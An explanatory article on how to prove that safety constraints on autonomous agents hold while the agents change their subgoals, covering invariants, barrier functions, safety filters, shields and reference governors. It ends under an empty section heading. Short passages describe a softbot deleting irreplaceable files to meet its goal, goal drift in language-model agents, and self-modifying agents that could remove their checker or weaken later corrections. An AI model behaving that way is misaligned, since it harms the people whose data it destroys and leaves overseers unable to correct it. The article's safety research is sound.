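# Agents that revise their own subgoals under provably invariant constraints

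## What does it mean to change subgoals while a constraint stays fixed?

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that carries out a task over many steps without a person choosing each one. On a long task, it meets situations its designers did not foresee and has to change its intermediate aims, for example by taking another route or repairing a failed step. The designers usually want certain limits to hold whatever its current aim. For example, a delivery robot may choose its own route but must not run into people, and a program that tidies a disk may choose which files to compress but must not destroy the only copy of one. Researchers in control theory, program verification and machine learning have asked whether anyone can prove that such limits will hold without knowing in advance which aims the agent will adopt.

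*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes "transient goals", such as parking a car or charging a battery to 80%, which end when the agent reaches or abandons them, from "invariant goals", such as avoiding collisions or keeping a bank balance positive, which never end. An agent needs both, since a car with only invariant goals could satisfy them by staying in the garage for ever. The difference matters a great deal for proofs, so it is safer to use separate names than to call both goals. A top-level constraint is a limit that must hold at every step, set by the designer or by the principal, the person whose task it is. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the agent sets for itself and may replace.

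The navigation agent in *NavHarness* (2026) changes its subgoals while its original instruction stays fixed. It follows written directions through a building and sets itself one local goal at a time, such as walking towards a yellow chair and then turning left. If it meets an unexpected stairway, it replaces that goal with a corrective one, returning to the corridor, and then resumes the route. The original instruction constrains the new goal, and the unfinished part of the route stays on the agent's list. However, there is no proof that the constraint will hold, because the instruction guides the component that writes the goals, but that component could still write a bad one.

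### States, actions and what a constraint can require

A state is a description of everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a robot on wheels, this might be its position, heading and speed. An action is something the agent can do to change the state, and the dynamics are the rule that gives the next state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that two fields write this rule differently. Control theorists usually write the next state as f(s, a) + η, where s is the present state, a is the action and η is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers write a probability distribution over next states. The choice affects the guarantee, because a bound on η lets one ask for a limit that holds under every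 disturbance within the bound, whereas a probabilistic rule often yields only a limit that holds with high probability.

A plan is a series of actions that the agent expects to lead from the present state to one where its goal holds. A subgoal is a set of states to reach along the way. Replacing a subgoal changes where the agent is heading but doesn't change the dynamics.

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the two classes of constraint that researchers still use. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport's motive was practical, according to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). Earlier proof methods dealt with programs that finish and return a result, but few of the algorithms that interested Lamport were supposed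 to finish. Long-running agents are similar, since they generally aren't supposed to finish either.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness properties. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Deliver the parcel without ever hitting a wall" splits into a safety part (no collision) and a liveness part (the parcel arrives).

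A top-level constraint, as defined above, is a safety property, and safety proofs rest on invariants. Progress on subgoals is a liveness property, which needs a different kind of proof. Such a proof typically uses a quantity that decreases with progress and cannot decrease forever.

### The inductive invariant

*State Machines* (2015), a chapter of MIT course notes, gives a small example of a robot that starts at (0, 0) on an infinite grid and moves only diagonally, so each move raises or lowers each coordinate by one. The robot can never reach (1, 0). The sum of its coordinates starts at 0 and changes by −2, 0 or 2 with each move, so it is always even, but the coordinates of (1, 0) add up to 1.

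To prove that a property is invariant, one shows that it holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. It then always holds, by induction on the number of steps, because a first failure would require a permitted step that breaks the property, and no such step exists. Robert Floyd formulated this principle in 1967 as a tool for checking programs.

A proof of this form doesn't depend on the robot's subgoal, so it holds however the subgoal changes. Suppose the robot sets out for (4, 0), switches to (−2, 6) after three moves, then starts choosing moves at random. The sum stays even because the proof covers all four moves from every square. If the robot adopts (1, 0) as a subgoal, it will wander forever without getting there, and the sum will still be even after every move.

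The step-by-step argument can fail even for a property that is true of every reachable state. The robot can never reach (1, 0), for example, but the argument fails to show this because a single diagonal move leads there from (2, 1). The robot can never reach (2, 1) either, but proving that requires the even sum. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024) therefore distinguishes an invariant, which is true of all reachable states, from a preserved predicate, which carries over from any state where it holds to every possible next state. Lamport calls a preserved predicate that also holds at the start an inductive invariant. Most of the work in a safety proof is finding an inductive invariant strong enough to imply the designer's constraint.

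### A robot in a warehouse

A robot that carries boxes around a warehouse might choose its own waypoints, the spots on the floor it drives to next. Its top-level constraint is never to hit a wall. Unlike the grid robot's moves, its motors allow it to violate the constraint, because it can accelerate while facing a wall. A proof covering every available action would therefore fail, so something has to restrict the actions.

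An action can avoid contact at the next instant and still make a later collision unavoidable. A robot travelling at full speed a hand's breadth from the wall has touched nothing yet but can no longer brake in time, like the grid robot at (2, 1). The proof therefore needs a smaller set of states, called the safe set, in which the constraint holds and can still be kept in future. From any state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the robot in the set under every disturbance the model allows. A robot that starts in the set and takes only such actions never leaves it. Control theorists call this forward invariance, and one of their main tools for establishing it is the control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin and limits how fast it may shrink.

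The permitted actions depend on the robot's position and speed, the walls and the dynamics, but not on the waypoint. At a given position and speed, they stay the same even if the robot replaces its waypoint ten times a minute. The work can therefore be split between a proposer, an untrusted component that suggests waypoints and actions by any method, and a checker, a trusted component that admits, changes or rejects the suggestions. If the proposer chooses a waypoint behind a wall with no way round, the robot stops before the wall and doesn't deliver the box.

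### What an agent may revise

The waypoint is the robot's target, and targets are the easiest thing to revise. The problems they cause are mostly with liveness. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives a method for revising an agent's strategy when its goals change, where the goals are written in a logic for finite sequences of events. A new goal may conflict with existing goals, so that no strategy can guarantee them all. The method detects such conflicts, but the paper leaves resolving them to future work.

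Whether a constraint keeps its influence on an agent depends partly on where the designer puts it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes goal drift in agents that work from a growing body of text, where intermediate results and error messages pile up until the original task specification has little influence. One remedy it proposes is to repeat the specification in the text at intervals. A constraint that exists only as a sentence in that text can lose influence in the same way, but enforcing it with a separate checker avoids this problem.

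An agent may also revise its model of the world, which can invalidate the proof, because the designer computed the safe set from the assumed dynamics. Suppose the warehouse robot learns that the floor is more slippery than it had assumed. Its stopping distance is longer than it had calculated, so the safe set is smaller, and the robot may already be outside it. A proof for a learning agent has to cover every model the agent might hold or leave enough margin for errors in the model.

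The early history of adaptive control, the branch of control theory that studies systems that adjust themselves as they run, shows that this worry is justified. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the MIT rule, a widely known method from 1958 that adjusted a controller's parameters in whatever direction reduced its current error. This seemingly sensible rule could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Later researchers instead derived the adjustment rule from a proof of stability.

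The deepest revision an agent can make is to its own plan or code. An inductive argument covers only the permitted steps, and an edit can add a step. If an edit gives the grid robot a sideways move, the sum stops being even the first time the robot uses it. An edit might also remove the checker. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) goes further, arguing that monitoring, sandboxing and reward design are incomplete safeguards for an agent that can alter what it can represent, how it learns, or which edits to itself it accepts. Such an agent could keep performing well while later corrections become less effective.

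Real systems combine these revisions. When a language-model agent writes a script to reach a new subgoal, it changes its subgoal and its code at once, so a proof that covers only the change of subgoal guarantees little about the outcome.

### Provable, trained and tested

There are three kinds of grounds for claiming that the robot will not hit a wall. One is that its designers trained it to avoid walls by penalising collisions until they became rare. This training shapes the robot's behaviour in similar situations, but gives no assurance about a waypoint unlike any it met in training.

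Testing and inspection give weaker assurance than proof that a constraint will hold. Owicki and Lamport (1982) wrote that experience had shown that programs with several processes could still contain errors after very careful inspection, and that only rigorous proof could establish that they were correct. Testing would also take too long. Sifakis says safety-critical systems must fail no more than around once in a hundred million hours of operation, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. A single robot would need more than eleven thousand years to accumulate that many hours. Changing subgoals adds to the problem, because hours spent pursuing old subgoals are weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it pursues new ones.

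A proof covers every sequence of permitted steps in a model, including those that serve subgoals nobody has thought of. For example, Vernade and colleagues approximate each joint of a simulated running robot by the equation of a damped spring and gather everything the equation leaves out into a disturbance term. They note that the model is useful if that term is small. Whether a theorem about the equation carries over to a real machine depends on whether the real disturbances stay within the assumed bound, and only measurement can support that. The warehouse robot's proof likewise assumes a map, a braking force and a sensor error, so it doesn't cover a wall missing from the map. "Provably invariant" always means provably invariant in a stated model, so testing is still needed to check the model.

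### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

The question took a recognisable shape in Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). The paper starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, which takes priority over obeying orders. In one example, a software robot, or "softbot", is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible and computationally tractable way to make them safe.

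They considered designing each agent's reactions carefully enough to prevent harm, but rejected the idea partly because a designer would have to repeat the work for every goal, and a general-purpose agent has many. They wanted constraints that stay fixed while the goals change. Their main constraint, "dont-disturb", takes a condition and requires that wherever it held at the start, it still holds after every action. For the softbot, the condition is that each file either still exists or is on tape. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start, so any set of these constraints is consistent.

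The planner enforces the constraints as it builds a plan, checking each effect of an action against each constraint before adding the action. When an effect would violate a constraint, as deleting a paper that is not on tape would, the planner has four possible responses. It can ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, it can plan to prevent those circumstances. It can add steps so that the constraint still holds after the action, or it can reject the action and look for another way. The first two responses don't apply to the paper, so the softbot must either archive the file before deleting it or leave it alone. If it archives the file, archiving becomes a new subgoal, which the agent has only because of the constraint. If there is no harmless way to free the space, the agent declines the order because the constraint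 takes priority.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, its actions have fully predictable effects, and nothing else changes the world. If a colleague wipes the backup tape, the guarantee fails. Weld and Etzioni considered how to weaken these assumptions the most important question they left open.

Three fields have each worked on part of this problem. Adaptive control, which began in the 1950s with autopilots for aircraft whose flying conditions varied too widely for fixed settings, studies how a system can revise its model, usually while tracking a target that someone else supplies. Formal verification and planning address how an agent can revise its plan. In that area, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) explicitly responds to the call with agents that recheck their plans after learning has altered them.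 Reinforcement learning, which took form towards the end of the 1980s, contributed agents that learn from reward how to act and, in some designs, which subgoals to pursue. Language-model agents with access to tools are a recent form of softbot. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lets such agents create and replace subgoals under a task contract, a structured statement, approved by the principal, of the effects the task may and may not have. Its safety proof, like the one for the softbot, is conditional. It assumes, among other things, that every protected effect passes through the checker.

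## How can one prove that a system never leaves a safe set?

The proof for the robot on the grid covered four moves from every square. A warehouse robot moves continuously, so its moves can't be listed this way. But a continuous path can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so a proof can focus on what the system does there.

### Nagumo's condition

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo turned this observation into a theorem in 1942. It describes the set by a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states that the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt, the rate at which h changes as the system moves, is at least zero at every point of the boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains this condition geometrically as the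 requirement that the system's velocity point into the set or along its edge.

The theorem has two technical conditions. First, h must have a nonzero slope at the boundary. For example, h = (10 − x)³ is positive in front of a wall at x = 10 and negative behind it, but its slope at the wall is zero. Its rate of change there is zero even for a robot driving straight through, so the robot would wrongly pass the test. Second, the velocity must not vary too abruptly from one state to the next, a condition that *Characterizing Safety* (2019) includes in its statement of the theorem. This ensures that each state has only one possible future. Without it, a system could start on the boundary with zero velocity and still leave the safe set.

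Nagumo's theorem concerns a system with no actions left to choose, such as a robot with a fixed controller. For a robot that can still choose its actions, the corresponding idea is a controlled invariant set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set that at least one feedback policy makes forward invariant, where a feedback policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. The warehouse robot needs a controlled invariant set that lies inside the constraint as its safe set.

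### Why the safe set is smaller than it looks

Suppose the warehouse robot is at position x, in metres, and moves at speed v towards a wall at x = 10. Its motor can set the acceleration u anywhere between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The constraint is x ≤ 10, so the robot may stop at the wall but not go past it.

The set of all states with x ≤ 10 fails Nagumo's test, even though it is the obvious candidate for the safe set. The distance 10 − x shrinks at rate v, so it is still shrinking when a robot moving forwards reaches the wall. This rate doesn't depend on the acceleration, so no choice of u can help at that instant. The robot a hand's breadth from the wall was also too late to brake, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

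Ames and colleagues describe a way to find a smaller set that works. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre and defines h as the least clearance the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the robot, the manoeuvre is full braking. Stopping from speed v takes v seconds and covers v²/2 metres, so

h = 10 − x − v²/2.

This is the gap that would remain between the robot and the wall once the robot had stopped. At x = 9 and v = 1 the gap is half a metre, so the robot is safe. At x = 9 and v = 2 the gap is −1 metre, because the robot needs two metres to stop and has only one. It hasn't reached the wall yet, but it will hit it at about 1.4 metres per second or faster whatever it does.

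The choice of manoeuvre affects which states the proof allows. If the designer had assumed braking at half power, the stopping distance at v = 2 would be four metres, and the calculation would count x = 7 as lost too. The proof would still be valid, but it would forbid some safe states.

### Control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, where it may be too late for a gentle correction. Earlier methods that Ames and colleagues review avoided this by requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is far too strict. For the robot, x grows at rate v and v²/2 changes at rate uv, so dh/dt = −v(1 + u). Keeping dh/dt at or above zero requires u = −1 whenever the robot moves forwards, so it would have to brake fully even at the far end of the warehouse.

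A control barrier function lets the margin h shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. It requires that some available action always achieves dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h, which gives dh/dt ≥ −h. To see why this works, consider the product heᵗ, where t is time. It changes at rate (dh/dt + h)eᵗ, which the condition keeps at zero or above, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵗ. If h starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative.

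For the robot, the condition becomes v(1 + u) ≤ h, or u ≤ h/v − 1 when it moves forwards. When it is still or reversing inside the safe set, every acceleration satisfies the condition. At v = 2 the limits are as follows.

| Position x | Margin h | Highest permitted u |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 7 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |
| 9 | −1 | −1.5 (more than the brakes can give) |

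The safety filter applies the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, which it finds by minimising the squared difference between the two, subject to the condition on dh/dt. In the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, this condition is linear in the action, so the problem is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the robot, the filter needs only a single comparison. At x = 7 and v = 2, it leaves a proposal of −0.8 unchanged and replaces a proposal of 0.3 with −0.5.

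Ames and colleagues also report a converse. If a set is closed and bounded, its h has a nonzero slope at the boundary, and some controller keeps the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. So designers lose nothing in principle by looking for proofs of this form, but they still have to find h and pick α, and a cautious choice reduces performance.

### What the proof leaves out

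The waypoint does not appear in h, the limit on u, or the proof. Suppose the robot is at x = 7, moving at 2 metres per second towards a waypoint at x = 9, and the proposer replaces it with a waypoint at x = 12, behind the wall. The robot had to brake fully to stop at the old waypoint, and the filter permitted that. The proposer now asks for full acceleration to reach the new one, but the limit on u is the same as before the change, so the filter applies −0.5 instead.

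Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, make this separation their main argument for filters. They observe that most safe reinforcement learning methods certify one policy, so the guarantee may not carry over to another task. With a filter, designers can attach any learning algorithm to the system. The proposer can even be a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a filter to assisted motor racing without explicitly modeling the human driver's intentions.

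The separation does not extend to every setting that a language model might revise. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), describes systems in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor, revising settings every few seconds or minutes while a certified controller runs at millisecond rates. These settings include reference values, constraints and controller gains. The robot's proof covers a change to a reference value, which is like moving a waypoint, but changing a constraint changes h itself and so requires a new proof.

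### The least restrictive filter

The barrier filter brakes earlier than it has to. At x = 7 and v = 2, the robot could accelerate fully for another tenth of a second and still have 0.59 metres of margin. To build a filter that interferes as little as possible, researchers compute a reachability value function, which gives the smallest clearance the system will ever have from each state if it acts optimally under worst-case disturbances. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), the sign of this function separates states that have a safe continuation from those in which collision is unavoidable under the assumed models.

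For the robot moving forwards, the value function is the same h as before, because no action is safer than full braking, but the filter is different. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a minimally restrictive filter that accepts every proposal while the value is positive and switches to a safety controller at the boundary. A looser filter would admit states from which the worst case is a crash.

The function is hard to compute. The standard method solves an equation on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and four need 100 million. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit for computing safe sets and their controllers at three or four variables.

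Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the value function for systems with up to 13 variables. Some of the networks learn only a nonnegative correction, which is subtracted from the measured distance to the obstacles. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the system has represented, however inaccurate the network is. This rules out x = 11 but not x = 9 at v = 2, where too small a correction would leave the value positive. For this reason, Derajić calls the learned functions barrier candidates.

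### Predictive safety filters

Each time the proposer suggests an action, a predictive safety filter looks for a safe plan from the present state, which avoids computing a large safe set in advance. It needs only a small terminal safe set, computed beforehand, in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, this could be the set of states in which it stands still at x ≤ 10, where the controller does nothing.

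At each step, the filter searches for sequences of N actions that keep the system within the constraint throughout and bring it into the terminal set by the end. Among these, it picks one whose first action is closest to the proposed action, applies that first action and keeps the rest as a backup plan.

Suppose the robot plans three actions, each lasting one second. At x = 4 and v = 2, the proposer outputs u = 0. The plan 0, −1, −1 would take the robot to x = 6, then 7.5, then 8, where it would stop, so the filter accepts the proposal. At x = 6, the proposer has a new waypoint and outputs u = 1. If the robot speeds up now, it can't stop within the two remaining seconds, but the plan 0, −1, −1 still works and ends at x = 10, so the filter applies 0. At x = 8, the proposer outputs 1 again, but the only plans that still work begin with full braking.

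The filter can always build a new plan from the old one by dropping the action it has just applied and adding one at the end that keeps the system in the terminal set. When the robot reached x = 8, the actions −1, −1 remained, and adding 0 made the plan three actions long again. So if a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. This property is called recursive feasibility, and by induction it means that the constraint always holds. The proposer's waypoint affects which plan the filter picks, but not whether one exists.

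This argument requires that the system can stay in the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 version has a weaker requirement. The terminal controller must keep the system within the constraint, but the system may leave the terminal set. A new full-length plan may then not exist. If it doesn't, the algorithm looks for a plan one step shorter, which the stored plan guarantees exists, and continues in this way until the terminal controller takes over.

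Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper covers disturbances from outside the model. If a collision with a trolley pushes the robot from x = 8 to x = 9 at v = 2, no plan satisfies the constraint and the basic filter returns no instruction. The paper's method lets the plan break the constraint by as little as possible, in a way that provably brings the system back to states from which the original filter works. This helps if x = 10 is a painted line that the robot should get back behind, but not if it is a brick wall.

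A simpler design replaces the search with a single backup policy, such as "pull into the side bay and wait". Kim and colleagues compared three such filters in a simulated narrow hallway, with an obstacle moving at twice the robot's top speed. One filter accepted a proposal only if the robot could follow it for a tenth of a second and then retreat safely. Another, called gatekeeper, looked for any longer period, up to ten seconds, after which the robot could retreat safely. The third was based on barrier functions. All three kept the robot safe, but only gatekeeper got it to its goal. Gatekeeper left the proposer in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% and 28.8% for the others. These figures are averages over five runs of one scenario, but they show that filters with similar safety proofs can differ greatly in how much they let an agent achieve. Gatekeeper's advantage comes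 from simulating the proposer's own policy several seconds ahead, so a new subgoal, which changes that policy, requires a new check.

### Shields

When the system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. The method treats safety as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks the worst outcome the model allows. The algorithm first deletes every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. A state with no actions left also counts as unsafe, so the algorithm deletes the actions that could lead to it, and repeats this until nothing changes. It must finish because it has only finitely many actions to delete.

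A coarse model of the robot shows how this works. Let position x and speed v be whole numbers, and let each step change the speed by −1, 0 or 1. To be safe, assume the robot moves by its old or new speed, whichever is greater. At x = 10 and v = 1, every action takes the robot past the wall, so the state is lost. The same is true at x = 9 and v = 2. The state x = 8 and v = 2 is also lost, because even braking takes the robot to x = 10 at speed 1. At x = 7 and v = 2, braking takes the robot to x = 9 at speed 1, where it can still stop, while the other two actions lead to lost states. The shield therefore permits only braking there.

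The most permissive shield allows every action that any safe controller could take. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that this shield is unique, and that liveness properties generally have no such controller. Safety properties have one because an agent can mix safe choices freely, since each choice leaves it in a state with another safe choice. Liveness properties require progress, which mixing choices can prevent. For example, if two routes lead to a door, an agent that is always free to switch between them might never arrive.

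*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to learning agents. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save heating energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. The game has 602 states, and solving it gives a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and risk an overflow. The shield contains nothing about the agent's goal of saving energy. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the action the agent has chosen. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states that the guarantee holds during and after learning.

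Shields for continuous systems are simpler than an exact calculation but less precise. The coarse model rejects x = 8 at v = 2, although the exact calculation shows that there is still room to stop. A finer grid would recover this state but need more memory. *Uppaal Coshy*, a tool by Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), therefore compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. The computing time is proportional to the number of states, as *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) notes, but each variable the designer adds multiplies that number.

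### What every proof assumes

All these proofs assume that the model is correct, the filter has the true state, the actuators are strong enough, disturbances stay within a known bound, and every command to the motors passes through the filter.

If the model is wrong, the safe set is wrong, as with the slippery floor. For example, if the robot can brake at only 0.8, it needs 2.5 metres to stop from v = 2, so it will hit the wall from x = 8, a state that the filter counts as safe. Alshiekh and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their game. The agent wins by definition if the environment does something the model rules out, so the proof guarantees nothing from then on. Designers can allow for errors of known size, but if the agent revises the model as it acts, proving safety requires further argument.

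The barrier proof also assumes that the filter acts at every instant, whereas a real filter acts at intervals. If a robot is standing still one millimetre from the wall, the barrier condition permits full acceleration because the robot's speed is zero. In continuous time the limit would tighten as soon as the robot moved, but a filter that runs ten times a second would let it travel five millimetres first. In a survey of control barrier functions, Panja (2024) warns that the condition has to hold throughout each interval, or the system may leave the safe set.

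A filter also needs an accurate and recent measurement of the state. At 2 metres per second, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 0.4 metres, so a robot that appears to be at x = 8 may already be lost. *Physical AI* lists fresh estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements, alongside correct optimisation. The state must also include everything that affects safety. A shield that receives only the latest position can't distinguish a parked car from a speeding one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) prove in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a shield may need the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, and one more for each further derivative.

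Actuator limits are easy to overlook because the simplest barrier filter assumes that any action is available. At x = 9 and v = 2, its formula gives an acceleration of −1.5, which the brakes can't deliver. Panja adds that constraints can also conflict with each other. If a forklift is following closely, the robot may have to brake to avoid the wall but keep moving to avoid the forklift, and no acceleration does both. Each constraint then has its own safe set, but a state in both sets may still be unsafe.

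Designers can allow for a disturbance in this way only if they know its maximum size. If a sloping floor can accelerate the robot towards the wall by up to 0.2, they can count on only 0.8 of braking, so they use h = 10 − x − v²/1.6. At v = 2, the last safe position moves back from x = 8 to x = 7.5.

The last assumption concerns how the system is built, so no choice of h can guarantee it. If a maintenance program can send commands straight to the motors, the proof doesn't cover those commands. The filter also has to respond in time. *Physical AI* calls for a fallback in case the filter's optimisation fails, as in the Simplex architecture, where a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one. The proposer must not be able to interfere with whatever triggers the fallback.

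## Does the proof hold when the goal or the constraint changes midway?

The warehouse robot's filter corrects individual actions, so its proof still holds when the waypoint changes. On many machines, a checker can't access individual actions. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, takes a target pitch angle and works out the elevator movements itself. An unsuitable target alone can then break a limit, so the checker has to act on the target. Control theorists call a target a reference and this kind of checker a reference governor.

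### Moving the target only as far as is safe

A reference governor distinguishes the desired target r, which the proposer may change at any time, from the applied target g, which the machine's own controller follows. At step k it sets

g(k) = g(k−1) + κ(r − g(k−1)),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. If κ = 1, the applied target jumps to the desired one, and if κ = 0, it stays where it was. To choose κ, the governor predicts how the machine would move from its present state if the applied target then never changed again. It picks the largest κ for which this prediction satisfies the constraint at every future moment.

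Suppose a controller holds the pressure in a tank at 5, and the limit is 10. Whenever the target rises, the pressure overshoots it by 20% of the rise. The proposer asks for 10. A full step would peak at 11, so the governor scales the step by the largest κ that satisfies 5 + 1.2 × 5κ ≤ 10. This gives κ = 5/6 and an applied target of 9.17. The pressure peaks at exactly 10 and settles at 9.17. If the governor repeats the calculation after the pressure settles, κ is 5/6 again and the next target is 9.86. Each move closes five-sixths of the remaining gap, so the applied target approaches 10 but never reaches it.

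If the request is 9.5 instead, the first applied target is again 9.17, but a full step from there peaks at only 9.57, so the second applied target can be 9.5. Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this more generally for linear systems in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*. Under some technical conditions, the applied target equals the desired target after finitely many steps if the desired target stops changing and lies strictly inside what the constraints allow at rest.

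The safety proof doesn't depend on the desired target. Suppose the pressure is passing 8 on its way to the peak when the proposer changes its request to 30. The governor can search for a better target, but it doesn't have to find one. Before applying 9.17, it checked the whole path that follows from holding that target, including the part that remains. Keeping the old target (κ = 0) is therefore always safe, and by induction the constraint holds for any sequence of requests. This is recursive feasibility again, with the old target taking the place of the predictive filter's stored plan. The safe set now consists of pairs of a target and a state, because a state that is safe under one target may be unsafe under another.

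The proof still holds under disturbances if each prediction allows for every disturbance within the assumed bound. However, a large bound leaves few targets that pass the test. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues therefore estimate a slowly varying disturbance from measurements, cancel it through the controls, and guard only against the error in the estimate. They tested this on a simulated airliner that had to follow a pitch command while keeping its angle of attack within 2 degrees. The aircraft broke its limits without a governor, but stayed within them with either a conventional governor or the new one. The new one followed the command faster. In another simulation, of an aircraft with iced wings, the requested target was beyond the limit, and the governor kept the applied target just inside the limit. It would adjust an agent's unattainable subgoal in the same way.

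All of this assumes a fixed model. A governor that learns its model as it runs can't reuse yesterday's prediction so easily.

### A barrier function for the target

Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, treat the velocity of the applied target as an action and limit it with a control barrier function. They start from a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that measures how far the machine is from rest at the current target and never rises while the target stands still. Each target has a level Γ such that no state with V below Γ breaks the constraint. The margin Γ − V can shrink only when the target moves, and the barrier condition limits how fast it shrinks.

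The governor moves the target towards the desired one at a rate the designer has set. When the barrier condition rules out that velocity, the governor uses the nearest permitted one, which it computes directly from a formula. If there are several constraints, the method combines their margins into one smooth function that slightly underestimates the smallest of them, which makes the method a little more cautious.

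Keeping the target still (a velocity of zero) always satisfies the condition, as long as the margin isn't already negative. This takes no force, and the designer builds the actuator limits into the margin. A filter on single actions, by contrast, may require more braking than the brakes can deliver.

Nakano and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm that had to move round a circular obstacle, and it reached its target without contact from all 20 starting positions. Their theorem guarantees arrival only if the set of admissible targets is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them is also admissible. An obstacle in the middle of the arm's range generally rules that out. Without convexity, the theory guarantees that the arm stays safe and comes to rest, but it might rest against the obstacle's boundary with the target still on the other side.

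### When the limit itself moves

Holding the old target is safe only under the limit the governor checked it against. If the tank's limit drops from 10 to 9.5 while the pressure is still climbing, holding the target at 9.17 takes the pressure past the new limit.

The warehouse robot faces the same problem. At x = 7 and v = 2, with the wall at x = 10, its margin is 1 metre. Now someone puts a pallet across the aisle. If the pallet is at x = 9, the new margin is zero and full braking is just enough to avoid a collision. If it is at x = 8.5, the margin is −0.5 metres and the robot hits the pallet at 1 metre per second, although every action it took was correct under the old constraint.

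A proof can carry over to a new constraint only if the state at the moment of the change lies in the new safe set. Relaxing a constraint always meets this condition, because an agent that can keep a strict limit from a given state can also keep a looser one. Adding or tightening a constraint may not, depending on the system's state at that moment. In practice, computing a new safe set also takes time, and the system keeps moving meanwhile.

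### Assembling a shield at run time

Corsi and colleagues address the computing time by preparing one shield in advance for each atomic requirement, such as "stay out of this cell of the floor", and combining the relevant shields as the robot moves. They assume that the designer can list these requirements beforehand and that the constraint at any moment is some combination of them. Preparing a shield for every combination would be infeasible, because even the coarsest grid in their experiments has 400 cells, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

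The program combines shields in two steps. It first takes their intersection, keeping only the actions that every relevant shield permits. This can leave the robot in a dead end. Suppose a vehicle that can't stop or reverse approaches a junction with two exits, and one requirement forbids the left exit while another forbids the right. Each shield alone lets the vehicle enter the junction because it leaves one exit open, but together they leave none. The second step therefore applies the elimination procedure for ordinary shields to the intersection, removing the junction and every action that could lead into it.

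Combining the atomic shields discards no safe actions. Each atomic shield is the most permissive one for its requirement, so any controller that satisfies all the requirements and never reaches a dead end uses only actions in the shields' intersection. The result is the same shield that a computation from scratch would give, but it takes less time to compute because the program has fewer actions to examine.

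In the experiments, preparation took about three to nineteen minutes, depending on the grid. Assembling a shield then took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. But the simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so at these speeds a physical robot would have to slow down or wait for its shield. The method also can't handle a requirement that nobody listed.

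### Handing over from one shield to the next

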